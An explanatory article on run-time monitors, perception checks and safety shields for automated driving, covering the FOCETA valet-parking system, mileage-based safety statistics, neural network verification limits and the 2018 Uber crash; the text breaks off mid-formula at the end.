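# Run-time monitors and safety shields in automated driving

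## Automated driving systems and their learned parts

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle in place of a human driver. The engineering standard SAE J3016 sorts driving systems into six levels. The top three cover automated driving, and from level 4 upward the vehicle needs no human help (Esen and Liao, 2023, *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*). Driverless taxis in several American cities operate at level 4.

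Much of the software in automated vehicles comes from machine learning. Engineers train a neural network, a program with very many adjustable values, on examples of driving until its outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Tests before release can cover only some of the situations that will arise on the road, so developers add programs that check the vehicle while it drives. Run-time monitors report when something goes wrong. Enforcers, which include safety shields, replace a dangerous command before the vehicle carries it out.

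### One command, from camera to brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of an automated car. The car's sensors are cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and instruments that measure the car's own motion. Localisation software compares their readings with a stored map to work out where the car is. Perception software turns the readings into a list of objects, including the pedestrian, with a class, position, size and velocity for each. Prediction software estimates how each object will move over the next several seconds. Planning software then picks a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point along it. Here, the trajectory should end short of the pedestrian. The controller turns the trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes, and the actuators, the motors and valves that move those parts, carry out the commands. The computer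 repeats this cycle many times a second.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this modular chain as the dominant design of the past two decades. Engineers can debug, improve or replace one stage without changing the others, but each stage works only from what the previous stage delivers. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the prediction software predicts no path for them, the planner keeps the old speed, and the controller correctly follows that plan.

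### Which parts are learned

A *learning-enabled component* is a part of the vehicle's software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Object detectors are the most familiar example. They are trained because, as Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019) explain in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, it is very hard to write a correctness specification for camera-based perception from first principles. No engineer can state in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like, so developers collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians and use them in place of a specification.

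Developers have since extended learning to later stages of the driving software. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the software in the company's driverless taxis. One network combines camera, lidar and radar readings into objects and other features. A second, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lane is clear. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectory. These models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their outputs and installs those.

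Developers train driving networks in two main ways. In imitation learning, they adjust the network until it reproduces what human drivers did in recorded traffic. In reinforcement learning, the network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and the training program adjusts it toward those that earn a high reward, such as keeping a safe distance. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the two as successive phases, in which imitation gives a competent baseline and reinforcement learning then trains the network on rare and dangerous situations that recordings hardly contain.

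An *end-to-end* network merges the stages of the chain. In the simplest version, one network takes in camera images and outputs steering angles and acceleration commands, with no list of objects in between. Developers train the whole network at once by measuring the error at the output and carrying the correction back through every layer, so that the internal features come to suit the driving task as a whole. Nebot and Berrio Perez treat the 2024 release of version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving as the turning point, when a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code.

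Many recent systems called end-to-end still have separate parts with their own outputs. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a system end-to-end if developers train its parts together for the sake of the final plan, even if those parts produce maps, objects or grids of occupied space. Trajectories have become the dominant output in this research, and a controller turns them into commands. A trajectory consists of positions and times, which a program can compare with obstacles and the edges of the road while the car drives. A steering angle alone is much harder to judge because its effect depends on the car's speed and state. Guan and colleagues also point out that joint training can make it harder for engineers to find the part at fault when a merged network fails.

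Waymo gives a similar reason for stopping short of a pure end-to-end design. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that the company has consolidated its many specialised modules into a few large models, but that a separate onboard layer still checks every trajectory they propose against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo describes this layer as independent and AI-based, so it presumably has learned parts too. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that Waymo, Tesla and the British developer Wayve describe their learned driving systems in much the same way, despite the companies' public disagreements over sensors.

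### Conditions, monitors and enforcers

Engineers divide the life of each software version into two periods. *Design time* is before they release it, when they can train, test, stop and start again. *Run time* is when that version is driving. If a fault appears at run time, engineers use it in training and testing the next version.

Any claim that a version is safe applies to stated conditions, which the industry calls the *operational design domain*, or ODD. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, repeats SAE's definition of the ODD as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, place, time of day and the kind of road or traffic. Guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle must detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control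 to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. Detecting that the vehicle has left its ODD therefore requires some checking at run time.

A *run-time monitor* is a program that observes the running system and reports whether a stated condition holds. The condition can be as simple as a speed limit. An *enforcer* is a program that changes the system's commands so that a stated condition keeps holding.

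Ordinary cars already have a similar but simpler program, *automatic emergency braking* (AEB). This separate function computes the time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, and brakes hard when this time falls below a limit. A car that closes on a pedestrian 6 metres away at 3 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. AEB is standard on almost all light vehicles in the United States, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 press release from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA has proposed to give major carmakers until September 2031, two years longer than planned, to meet a stricter standard.

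A *safety shield* is an enforcer that a tool computes from a safety specification and a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. The engineer writes down what must never happen and how the car and the people around it can move, and the tool works out which commands to block. For an emergency brake, by contrast, the engineer chooses the trigger by hand.

### Recording a fault and changing a command

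Esen and Liao give run-time monitoring two purposes. It records abnormalities so that engineers can correct the component or the system at the next design step, and it enforces a safe action while the vehicle is still moving. Cheng and colleagues make the same distinction between "failure prevention monitors" and monitors that only report a violation.

A program that only records can report its result a minute late without harm, but one that enforces has to finish before the command reaches the actuators. False alarms are also more serious in an enforcer, because they can stop a car with traffic close behind it, while in a log they only waste an engineer's time. NHTSA is asking for data on this kind of braking without cause.

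Recording is becoming a legal duty across much of the world. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service and report on them. Each vehicle must also carry a data storage system to record safety-relevant data and keep it available for oversight (UN News, 2026).

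### The FOCETA parking system

Commercial driving software is mostly secret, so a research system is better suited to close study. FOCETA (Foundations for Continuous Engineering of Trustworthy Autonomy) was a European Union project on the safety of systems with learned parts. Its final reporting period ended in October 2023. One of its two main test cases was automated valet parking, in which the driver leaves the car at a drop-off zone and the car drives itself to a parking bay and later returns. The partners combined five techniques for analysing requirements, five for testing at design time and five for monitoring or enforcement at run time in a single parking scenario, according to the project's report on CORDIS, the EU research portal, *Foundations for Continuous Engineering of Trustworthy Autonomy*.

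Esen and Liao of the car parts supplier DENSO built the parking system in Prescan, a Siemens simulator that models the parking area, the car, its sensors and the people around it. The driving chain has five parts, two of which are learned.

| Part | Works from | Produces | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D object detector | Camera images | List of objects and their positions | Yes, a neural network |
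| Path planner | Map, destination, true obstacle positions from the simulator | Geometric path | No |
| Trajectory planner | Path | Target speed and steering | No |
| Emergency brake | List of objects | Adjusted targets, up to full braking | No |
| Trajectory tracker (the controller) | Target values | Signals to the simulated car | Yes, by reinforcement learning |

Two features of this chain affect how far its results apply to a real car. The path planner receives the true positions of obstacles from the simulator, so a detection error changes the car's motion only through the emergency brake. The detector also learned from synthetic images generated by Prescan itself, so its performance in Prescan does not measure its performance on real camera images.

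The safety goal is that a moving car must not collide with a pedestrian within the system's ODD. A stationary car counts as safe, so a person who walks into it does not violate the goal. This goal suits a car park but would be of little use on a motorway, where a stopped car is itself a danger.

The ODD limits the car's speed to between −1 and 2.8 metres per second, where negative values mean reversing. The upper limit is about 10 kilometres per hour, the legal limit for parking areas in many European countries. Acceleration must stay between −7 and 2 metres per second squared, where −7 is the hardest braking available. Driving lanes must be free of snow and ice and at least 3 metres wide, or 5 metres if traffic runs both ways.

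A car that travels at speed *v* and brakes at a constant rate *a* stops after a distance of *v*²/2*a*. At 2.8 metres per second and full braking, the car stops in 0.56 metres and 0.4 seconds. Each tenth of a second of delay before the brakes act adds another 0.28 metres. These short distances are one reason Esen and Liao expect valet parking to be among the first level 4 systems on sale.

The main difficulty is detecting pedestrians in time. In the main test scenario, two people walk out from between parked cars, and the nearer one may hide the farther one from the camera. The second person then steps into the car's path. Under one requirement, the brake must decelerate the car by at least 7 metres per second squared if the system detects a pedestrian within a set distance and the time to collision is below a set limit. The brake still meets this requirement if it does nothing about a pedestrian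 the system has not detected. Under a companion requirement, the detector must therefore locate every pedestrian within the same distance, up to a stated error. The safety goal depends on both requirements, and the detector relies on a neural network to meet the second.

Several run-time programs work alongside the chain. FuzzOD estimates how risky it is to rely on the detector's current output, while RTAMT and DejaVu check the system's behaviour against formally written requirements. TEMPEST, a tool from Graz University of Technology, computes the safety shield. When FuzzOD reports a high risk, it signals the shield, which stops the car. Engineers can later use the same report to choose new training images for the detector.

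## What testing and verification before release cannot show

Esen and Liao added run-time programs to their parking system because they think design-time measures alone can hardly assure a component, let alone a whole system, in a changing world. Before release, a developer can drive test miles, check the software against a written specification, prove properties of it mathematically and run it in simulation. All of these methods have limits, though the evidence from miles driven is now much stronger than when engineers first made this argument.

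### How many miles a safety claim takes

If a car fails at a rate of *r* per mile, and each mile is independent of the others, its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is about *e*⁻ʳⁿ when *r* is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, a developer must drive enough miles without a failure that a car with rate *r* would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting *e*⁻ʳⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so the distance is about 3/*r* miles.

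Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which makes the distance 272 million miles. If one death occurs, the requirement rises from 3/*r* to about 4.7/*r*, or 431 million miles at the 2025 rate.

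Stronger claims take longer. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a developer has to observe about 96 deaths, and at the human rate that takes 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock worked out the distances for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Injuries (77) | Crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
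| The rate is no higher than the human rate, given a record with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The size of the rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Esen and Liao quote a German estimate of the same order, in which Wachenfeld and Winner calculated in 2016 that a highly automated car would have to drive at least 6.62 billion test kilometres (about 4.1 billion miles) to show that it is safe from fatal accidents. These estimates date from a time when Google's whole test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

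### What the driverless record now supports

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for where in each city its cars drive most. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while average drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93.

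Waymo produced these figures itself, but outside researchers have found much the same. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, which they decided partly by judgement. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results differed by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

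Waymo's crash record is good evidence that on ordinary streets in the cities studied, its cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver. Comparing them with sober, attentive drivers is harder, because the average includes drunk and tired drivers and nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, and its cities get no appreciable snow. The record doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are. IIHS points out that companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles.

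The data on deaths are still inconclusive. Waymo's total happens to match the 272 million miles calculated above, but that figure applies to a fleet with no deaths and a constant failure rate. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and counts them together with serious injuries.

Waymo gathered these miles by running a taxi service, so they are evidence about software it had already released. Waymo calls the figures "retrospective validation". To approve a new version, it relies on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the version poses no unreasonable risk.

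### Updates, new cities and new roads

A software update can change the failure rate, so miles driven before it no longer count in full. If a developer restarted the count after each update, a fleet driving 5 million miles a week would need more than a year to reach 272 million miles, and the software would probably be updated several more times before then.

Waymo pools the miles driven by all versions of its driving system because smaller samples give less certain results, but a pooled average can hide a bad release. If the newest version had driven 5 million of the 271 million miles and had three times the usual rate of injury crashes, the total number of injury crashes would rise by less than 4%.

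An update meant to fix a known fault may not fully fix it. In a December 2025 recall, Waymo updated software that could let its cars pass school buses with flashing red lights. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car.

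Waymo has had better results in new cities. It reported in June 2026 that over 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta, its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a statistically significant difference. This is evidence that the driving skill carries over to unfamiliar streets. The evidence is weaker for the worst crashes. Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta, but an average driver would be expected to have only about 1.2 over that distance, with about a 30% chance of having none.

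In June 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The problem recurred, and on 11 November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. At the end of that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over closed freeway lanes and failures to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

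According to Waymo, the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. A crash count would have missed it, even if Waymo had included freeways in its comparison. Driving into a closed lane is dangerous even when no worker is there, and developers need ways to find such faults before someone gets hurt.

### No formula for a pedestrian

Engineers can make up for a lack of test miles if they can define correct behaviour and check the software against it. This is fairly easy for the parking system's controller. Esen and Liao require that the car's actual path never stray from the planned path by more than a set distance. A program can measure and compare the two paths.

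Their requirement that the object detector locate every nearby pedestrian is different, because it relates the detector's output to the people who are really there, and the detector receives only pixels. To turn this requirement into a mathematical condition on the network, someone would have to define which of all possible images contain a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write a definition that handles cases such as a child half hidden by a van, a person in a carnival costume and a life-size figure on an advertisement.

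Developers instead use labelled images, which define the right answer only for the images in the collection. The specification also then depends on what people chose to photograph and label. When Esen and Liao placed unfamiliar objects such as animals in the simulated car park, their detector usually failed to recognise them because the training images had contained none. These failures did not violate the written requirement, which covers only pedestrians.

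A partial specification can still be useful. Esen and Liao wrote one for the boxes that the detector draws around people. Its main measure is the overlap between the predicted box and the true box, divided by the size of the true box. A box slightly too large gets the full score, while one that cuts off an arm gets less, which makes sense if the car has to keep clear of the whole person. They combined this measure with a ratio of distances and used the result to train the detector further. The retrained detector made about as many accurate predictions as one trained for accuracy alone, and fewer unsafe ones. However, the measure requires the true box, which a simulator can supply for every frame but a car on the road doesn't have.

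### What a proof about a network covers

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a network has a stated property for every input in some set. Nobody can define the set of all images with pedestrians, so researchers usually choose a much smaller one. They take an image *x*₀ that the network classifies correctly and try to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image in which no pixel differs from *x*₀ by more than a small number ε. They call this property local robustness. It matters because changing even a single pixel can sometimes make a good network misclassify an image.

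To prove that a network will still label an image "pedestrian" when the pixels vary within ε, a verification tool calculates the range of values that each neuron, or small computing unit, can take. It works layer by layer, using the ranges from one layer to calculate those in the next. The proof is complete if the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for any other label.

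Often the ranges are too wide for that. In a common type of network, a neuron passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. When a neuron's range includes both positive and negative values, the tool may have to examine the two cases separately. With 50 such neurons there can be 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a thousand trillion. Good tools rule out most of them early, but the difficulty still grows quickly with the size of the network.

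Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. In 2022 the organisers added an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable values, but through 2025 most of the networks in the competition had a few million or fewer. The largest neural networks have more than a trillion.

Faster tools would help with size, but local robustness would still be a narrow property. A photograph of the same pedestrian taken one step later differs from the first by far more than ε. Researchers have extended the proofs to more realistic geometric changes of the whole image, such as rotations, but these proofs still start from a known picture. A proof of robustness also does not establish that the original answer was right. A network that misses a pedestrian in *x*₀ may also miss that pedestrian in every nearby image.

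Proofs can also help when engineers replace a network. Partners in FOCETA, the project behind the parking system, worked on proving that the old and new networks give similar outputs for the same inputs, such as the same most likely class. The rest of their outputs can still differ, so engineers have to establish the new network's other guarantees separately.

### Searching a simulator for failures

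Engineers can stage a near-collision thousands of times in a simulator without endangering anyone, but picking situations at random would waste most runs on uneventful driving. In *search-based testing*, a program uses the results of earlier runs to choose situations that are more likely to end badly.

The FOCETA partners applied this to the parking system with OpenSBT, a tool from the German research institute fortiss. They started with the scenario in which two people walk out from between parked cars, and chose what could vary, such as the time of day, the amount of rain, and whether the pedestrians were children, adults or elderly people. They then defined scores for each run, including the distance between the car and the pedestrian and the car's speed at its closest point. The worst cases combine a small distance with a high speed.

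The search uses an algorithm called NSGA-II, which imitates breeding. It runs a first batch of situations and keeps the most dangerous ones. If one situation has a smaller distance and another a higher speed, it can keep both. It then mixes the settings of the situations it kept, makes small random changes and runs the next batch.

About 30% of the test cases generated in this way were critical for the parking system, so dangerous situations were easy to find within its stated operating conditions. This percentage does not predict how often the car would be in danger on real trips, because the algorithm selects for dangerous situations. To calculate a failure rate, engineers would need to know how often each situation occurs in real car parks. A search that finds no critical cases is also hard to interpret, since the algorithm may have tried the wrong settings.

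Simulation is better at showing where a weakness lies. When the partners ran the scenario repeatedly, the car never came within half a metre of the first pedestrian. It hit the second only when that pedestrian was a child. An engineer can act on this straight away by retraining the detector or tightening a requirement.

Simulation results depend on how closely the simulator resembles the road. Generated images differ from real camera images, and simulated pedestrians follow their programmers' assumptions about how people walk. The simulator may therefore produce failures that never happen on the road and miss some that do. Engineers can narrow the gap by running the final code, and later the actual onboard computer, in the simulation. This tests timing and hardware, but the images may still be artificial.

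Engineers also have to think of a problem before they can simulate it. In another FOCETA test, a traffic-sign detector worked well when simulated scratches or snow affected a small part of the image but became unreliable when they affected a large part. The team learned this because the test conditions included scratches and snow.

Automated vehicles still have not driven enough miles to provide sufficient evidence about deaths, but reconstructions of real crashes provide some useful evidence. Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the sample consists of crashes between human drivers, so it cannot include a kind of crash that only a computer would cause.

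### The monitor needs assurance too

One objection to filling these gaps with monitors and enforcers is that a monitor is also software, and its developers have to assure it at design time with the same kinds of tests and proofs. If these are not good enough for the car, it is unclear why they would be good enough for the monitor.

A common argument is that a small checker with a written specification is much easier to assure than a large network. For example, a program that checks a parking system's rule for full braking needs only a few numbers, such as the distance, the closing speed and the deceleration. Engineers can read the whole program, test it on both sides of each limit, and often prove it correct for every possible input, which no one can do for the object detector.

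A checker also needs far fewer test cases than the car does. By the 3/*r* calculation, a checker must catch about 300 failures in a row before an engineer can claim that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. Waiting for 300 failures on the road could take years, but search-based testing can produce them in a simulator. The calculation assumes that the simulated failures are independent and resemble those that will happen on the road, but a search that keeps returning to the same weakness may produce 300 versions of one failure.

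The reply is convincing for checkers of this kind, as long as the written rule describes the danger and the checker receives correct information. If the detector misses a person, even a flawless checker of the braking rule will report no violation, because it uses the detector's list of objects. A separate sensor would help, though heavy rain or darkness may degrade both sensors. An enforcer also needs a safe action to switch to and enough time to carry it out. A shield computed from a wrong model may block the wrong commands.

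The reply also assumes that someone can write the specification. Cheng and colleagues separate monitors that have a precise specification from those that judge a network indirectly, for example by checking whether the camera images still resemble the training data. Most perception monitors are indirect. FuzzOD, the perception monitor in the parking system, compares the detector's output with depth and motion estimates from another trained network, and Esen and Liao acknowledge that these estimates are not always precise. Developers have to test such a monitor in much the same way as the detector it checks.

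## Detecting when perception is unreliable

During development, engineers can compare an object detector's boxes with hand-drawn ones. A car on the road has no such reference, so a perception monitor has to rely on indirect evidence that the detector may be wrong.

The confidence score that the detector attaches to each object is the easiest evidence to obtain, but it is weak because neural networks often give wrong answers with high confidence. In *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026), a monitor trained on these scores alone failed to flag 17% to 42% of the images in which the detector had missed an object, depending on the detector and the image set. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence inside the network, in the camera image, in the sequence of detections and in other sensors.

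### Activity inside the network

Each neuron in the detector's neural network produces a number, and a monitor can read these numbers while the detector runs. Before release, engineers pass the training images through the trained network and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in a chosen layer. On the road, the monitor checks whether the current values lie within the recorded ranges. If a neuron stayed between 0 and 3.1 on every training image and now produces 5.4, the monitor raises an alarm.

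A variant marks each neuron as on if its value is above zero and off otherwise, and stores every combination that occurred in training. Even a million training images can produce only a tiny fraction of the combinations possible in a layer of 50 neurons. A harmless new image may easily produce a combination that was not stored, so engineers can set the monitor to accept any combination that differs from a stored one in only a few neurons.

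A monitor that checks ranges is more likely to miss a problem. If two neurons were each active on many training images but never on the same one, an image that activates both still falls within both ranges, so the monitor raises no warning. Both methods also fail when the detector misses a pedestrian while its neuron activations look normal.

Keser and Knoll instead trained a small network to use the activity in four layers of a detector to recognise images in which the detector misses at least one vehicle or person. To create the training examples, they ran the already trained detector on labelled driving images that had not been used to train it, and marked the images with misses. The monitor adds less than a millisecond per image.

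The monitor was tested with two detectors on two public collections of driving images, KITTI and BDD100K. It missed 3% of the faulty images in the best case and 21% in the worst. In the worst case, an older method that reads only the last layer missed 6% of the same images.

The 3% miss rate is less impressive given the false alarms, which made up about 31% of all alarms in that test, based on the scores that Keser and Knoll report. They also report that the monitor scored 0.72 for ranking faulty images above faultless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At that score, a monitor that catches 97% of the faulty images will normally also flag more than half of the faultless ones.

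Keser and Knoll attribute some false alarms to gaps in the human labels. In their two examples, however, the detector had found the unlabelled objects, so there was no miss to report. They also define a fault broadly, counting an image as faulty even if the detector misses only a distant parked car that poses no danger.

### Unfamiliar images

A detector is more likely to fail on images unlike those it learned from. Such an image may contain a new kind of object, such as a crate in the road (a *semantic shift*), or show a familiar street in fog or at dusk (a *covariate shift*). An *out-of-distribution score* measures how far an image is from the training images.

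Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, compute such scores without access to the detector. A large general-purpose image network first turns every training image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises its content. In the simplest version, the monitor stores only the average of these vectors, *f̄*. On the road, the same network turns each camera image into a vector *f*, and the monitor computes

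cos(*f*, *f̄*) = (*f* · *f̄*) / (‖*f*‖ ‖*f̄*‖).

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The monitor reports the image as unfamiliar when the result falls below a chosen threshold. An average can mislead if the training images fall into separate groups, such as city streets and country roads, because it may resemble neither. More elaborate versions therefore estimate how densely the training vectors cluster around *f*.

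Keser and colleagues compared four image networks on twelve real and synthetic datasets. Their method recognised unfamiliar images better than earlier methods did. When they removed the flagged images, a separate driving network was more accurate on the rest, which is evidence that the method's scores are related to real errors.

Unfamiliar images are only loosely related to detector errors. A detector may cope well with its first snowfall, which makes the monitor's alarm false. The detector may also miss an ordinary pedestrian on an ordinary street without triggering an alarm. A small object far ahead is also hard for the monitor to flag, since it may barely change the summary of the whole image.

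Researchers often compare these methods with a measure called FPR95. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then measure what share of unfamiliar images also pass. This threshold rejects 5% of familiar images, so a car that checks ten images a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

### Detections that change over time

A consistency monitor needs only the detector's object lists from successive images. It matches the objects in one list with those in the next, for example by pairing the boxes that overlap most, then checks the lists against rules that engineers have written. A pedestrian should not become a vehicle or move five metres in a tenth of a second, and a car in full view should not vanish. If a pair of lists breaks a rule, the monitor raises an alarm.

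A detector that makes the same mistake in every image satisfies all of these rules. If it never detects a certain pedestrian, that person is missing from every list, so there is no change for the monitor to flag. The monitor also raises false alarms when someone walks behind a van, or when two people cross paths and it pairs their bounding boxes wrongly.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. The official investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a record of how the software classified her. (NTSB is the American board that investigates transport accidents.)

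| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
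| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time Uber's software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's design then suppressed braking for one second so that the system could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had introduced this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the pause, the design allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision entirely. Braking could no longer do that, so the software sounded a warning and began a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was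 travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit the pedestrian. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of a mobile phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

A consistency monitor could have raised an alarm in time. Uber limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour. The object's classification changed to bicycle 2.6 seconds before the collision, when the recorded speeds indicate that the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact. The classification had already changed at least four times by then. When the software registered the emergency, only about 22 metres remained. But a car that brakes whenever a classification changes may also brake for many harmless objects, and Uber was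 trying to avoid unnecessary braking.

The car, a Volvo, had a factory-fitted emergency brake that could detect pedestrians. The brake switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own brake active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

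After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. It also removed the one-second pause and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic emergency braking could stay enabled. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, Uber said false hard braking had not increased. But Uber was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, which provides little evidence about false braking on faster roads.

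### Comparison with another sensor or cue

An independent sensor can reveal an object that the detector has missed from the start. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) compare the object lists from two networks, one using camera images and the other using lidar. Their monitor computes a zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, size and braking ability. It discards objects outside this zone so that disagreements about things far from the car's path do not raise an alarm. If the remaining objects do not agree within set limits, the monitor marks the perception output as invalid. Aslam and colleagues tried the method on a model car in a laboratory and described its behaviour in a few scenarios, but did not measure error rates.

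A disagreement shows that at least one list is wrong, but not which one. Some disagreements are also harmless, since the two sensors take their readings at slightly different times. The monitor misses an error when both sensors fail together. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) makes it a design principle that a monitor must not share a dangerous cause of failure with the network it checks. Shared causes make joint misses more common. If camera and lidar each miss one pedestrian in 100 and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. But if half of the camera's misses happen in conditions where the lidar also fails, such as heavy rain, both miss the same person once in 200.

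FuzzOD, the parking system's perception monitor, analyzes the camera images a second time instead of using a second sensor. It takes depth and motion estimates from the rigidmask network and calculates how well they fit the detector's boxes. The fit is poor if the detector draws a box around a pedestrian but the estimates indicate no object there, or if the estimates indicate a nearby object where the detector has drawn no box.

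FuzzOD uses fuzzy logic to turn the mismatch into a risk level. Fuzzy logic lets a mismatch count as large to a degree between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary logic classes it as either large or not large. As an illustration, suppose a rule states that the risk is high if the mismatch is large and the object is near. If the mismatch counts as large to degree 0.7 and the object as near to degree 0.6, a common convention is to take the smaller number, so the rule supports a high risk to degree 0.6. FuzzOD then combines the results of all its rules into one risk level. Fuzzy logic suits imprecise estimates because a small error in the estimated depth shifts the risk slightly instead of switching an alarm on or off.

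Esen and Liao tried FuzzOD on animals that their detector had not been trained to recognise. The depth and motion estimates do not depend on the detector's list of classes, so FuzzOD raised the risk level and passed the signal to the safety shield.

The paper does not report how often FuzzOD noticed an animal, how often it raised the risk in an empty lane, or how long it took, so the test shows that the mechanism can work, but not how well. Like the detector, FuzzOD uses camera images, so a dirty lens or a dark corner could mislead both.

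### Predicting a violation before it happens

Many perception errors do no harm. If a detector labels a horse-drawn carriage as a truck but the car keeps a safe distance from it, nobody is in danger. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), who give this example in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, built monitors that predict whether the vehicle is about to break a safety requirement, whatever the cause.

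In their driving test, a network steered a simulated car from camera images. The requirement was to stay within 5 metres of the centre line, so they defined a safety metric

*y* = |distance from the centre line| − 5 metres,

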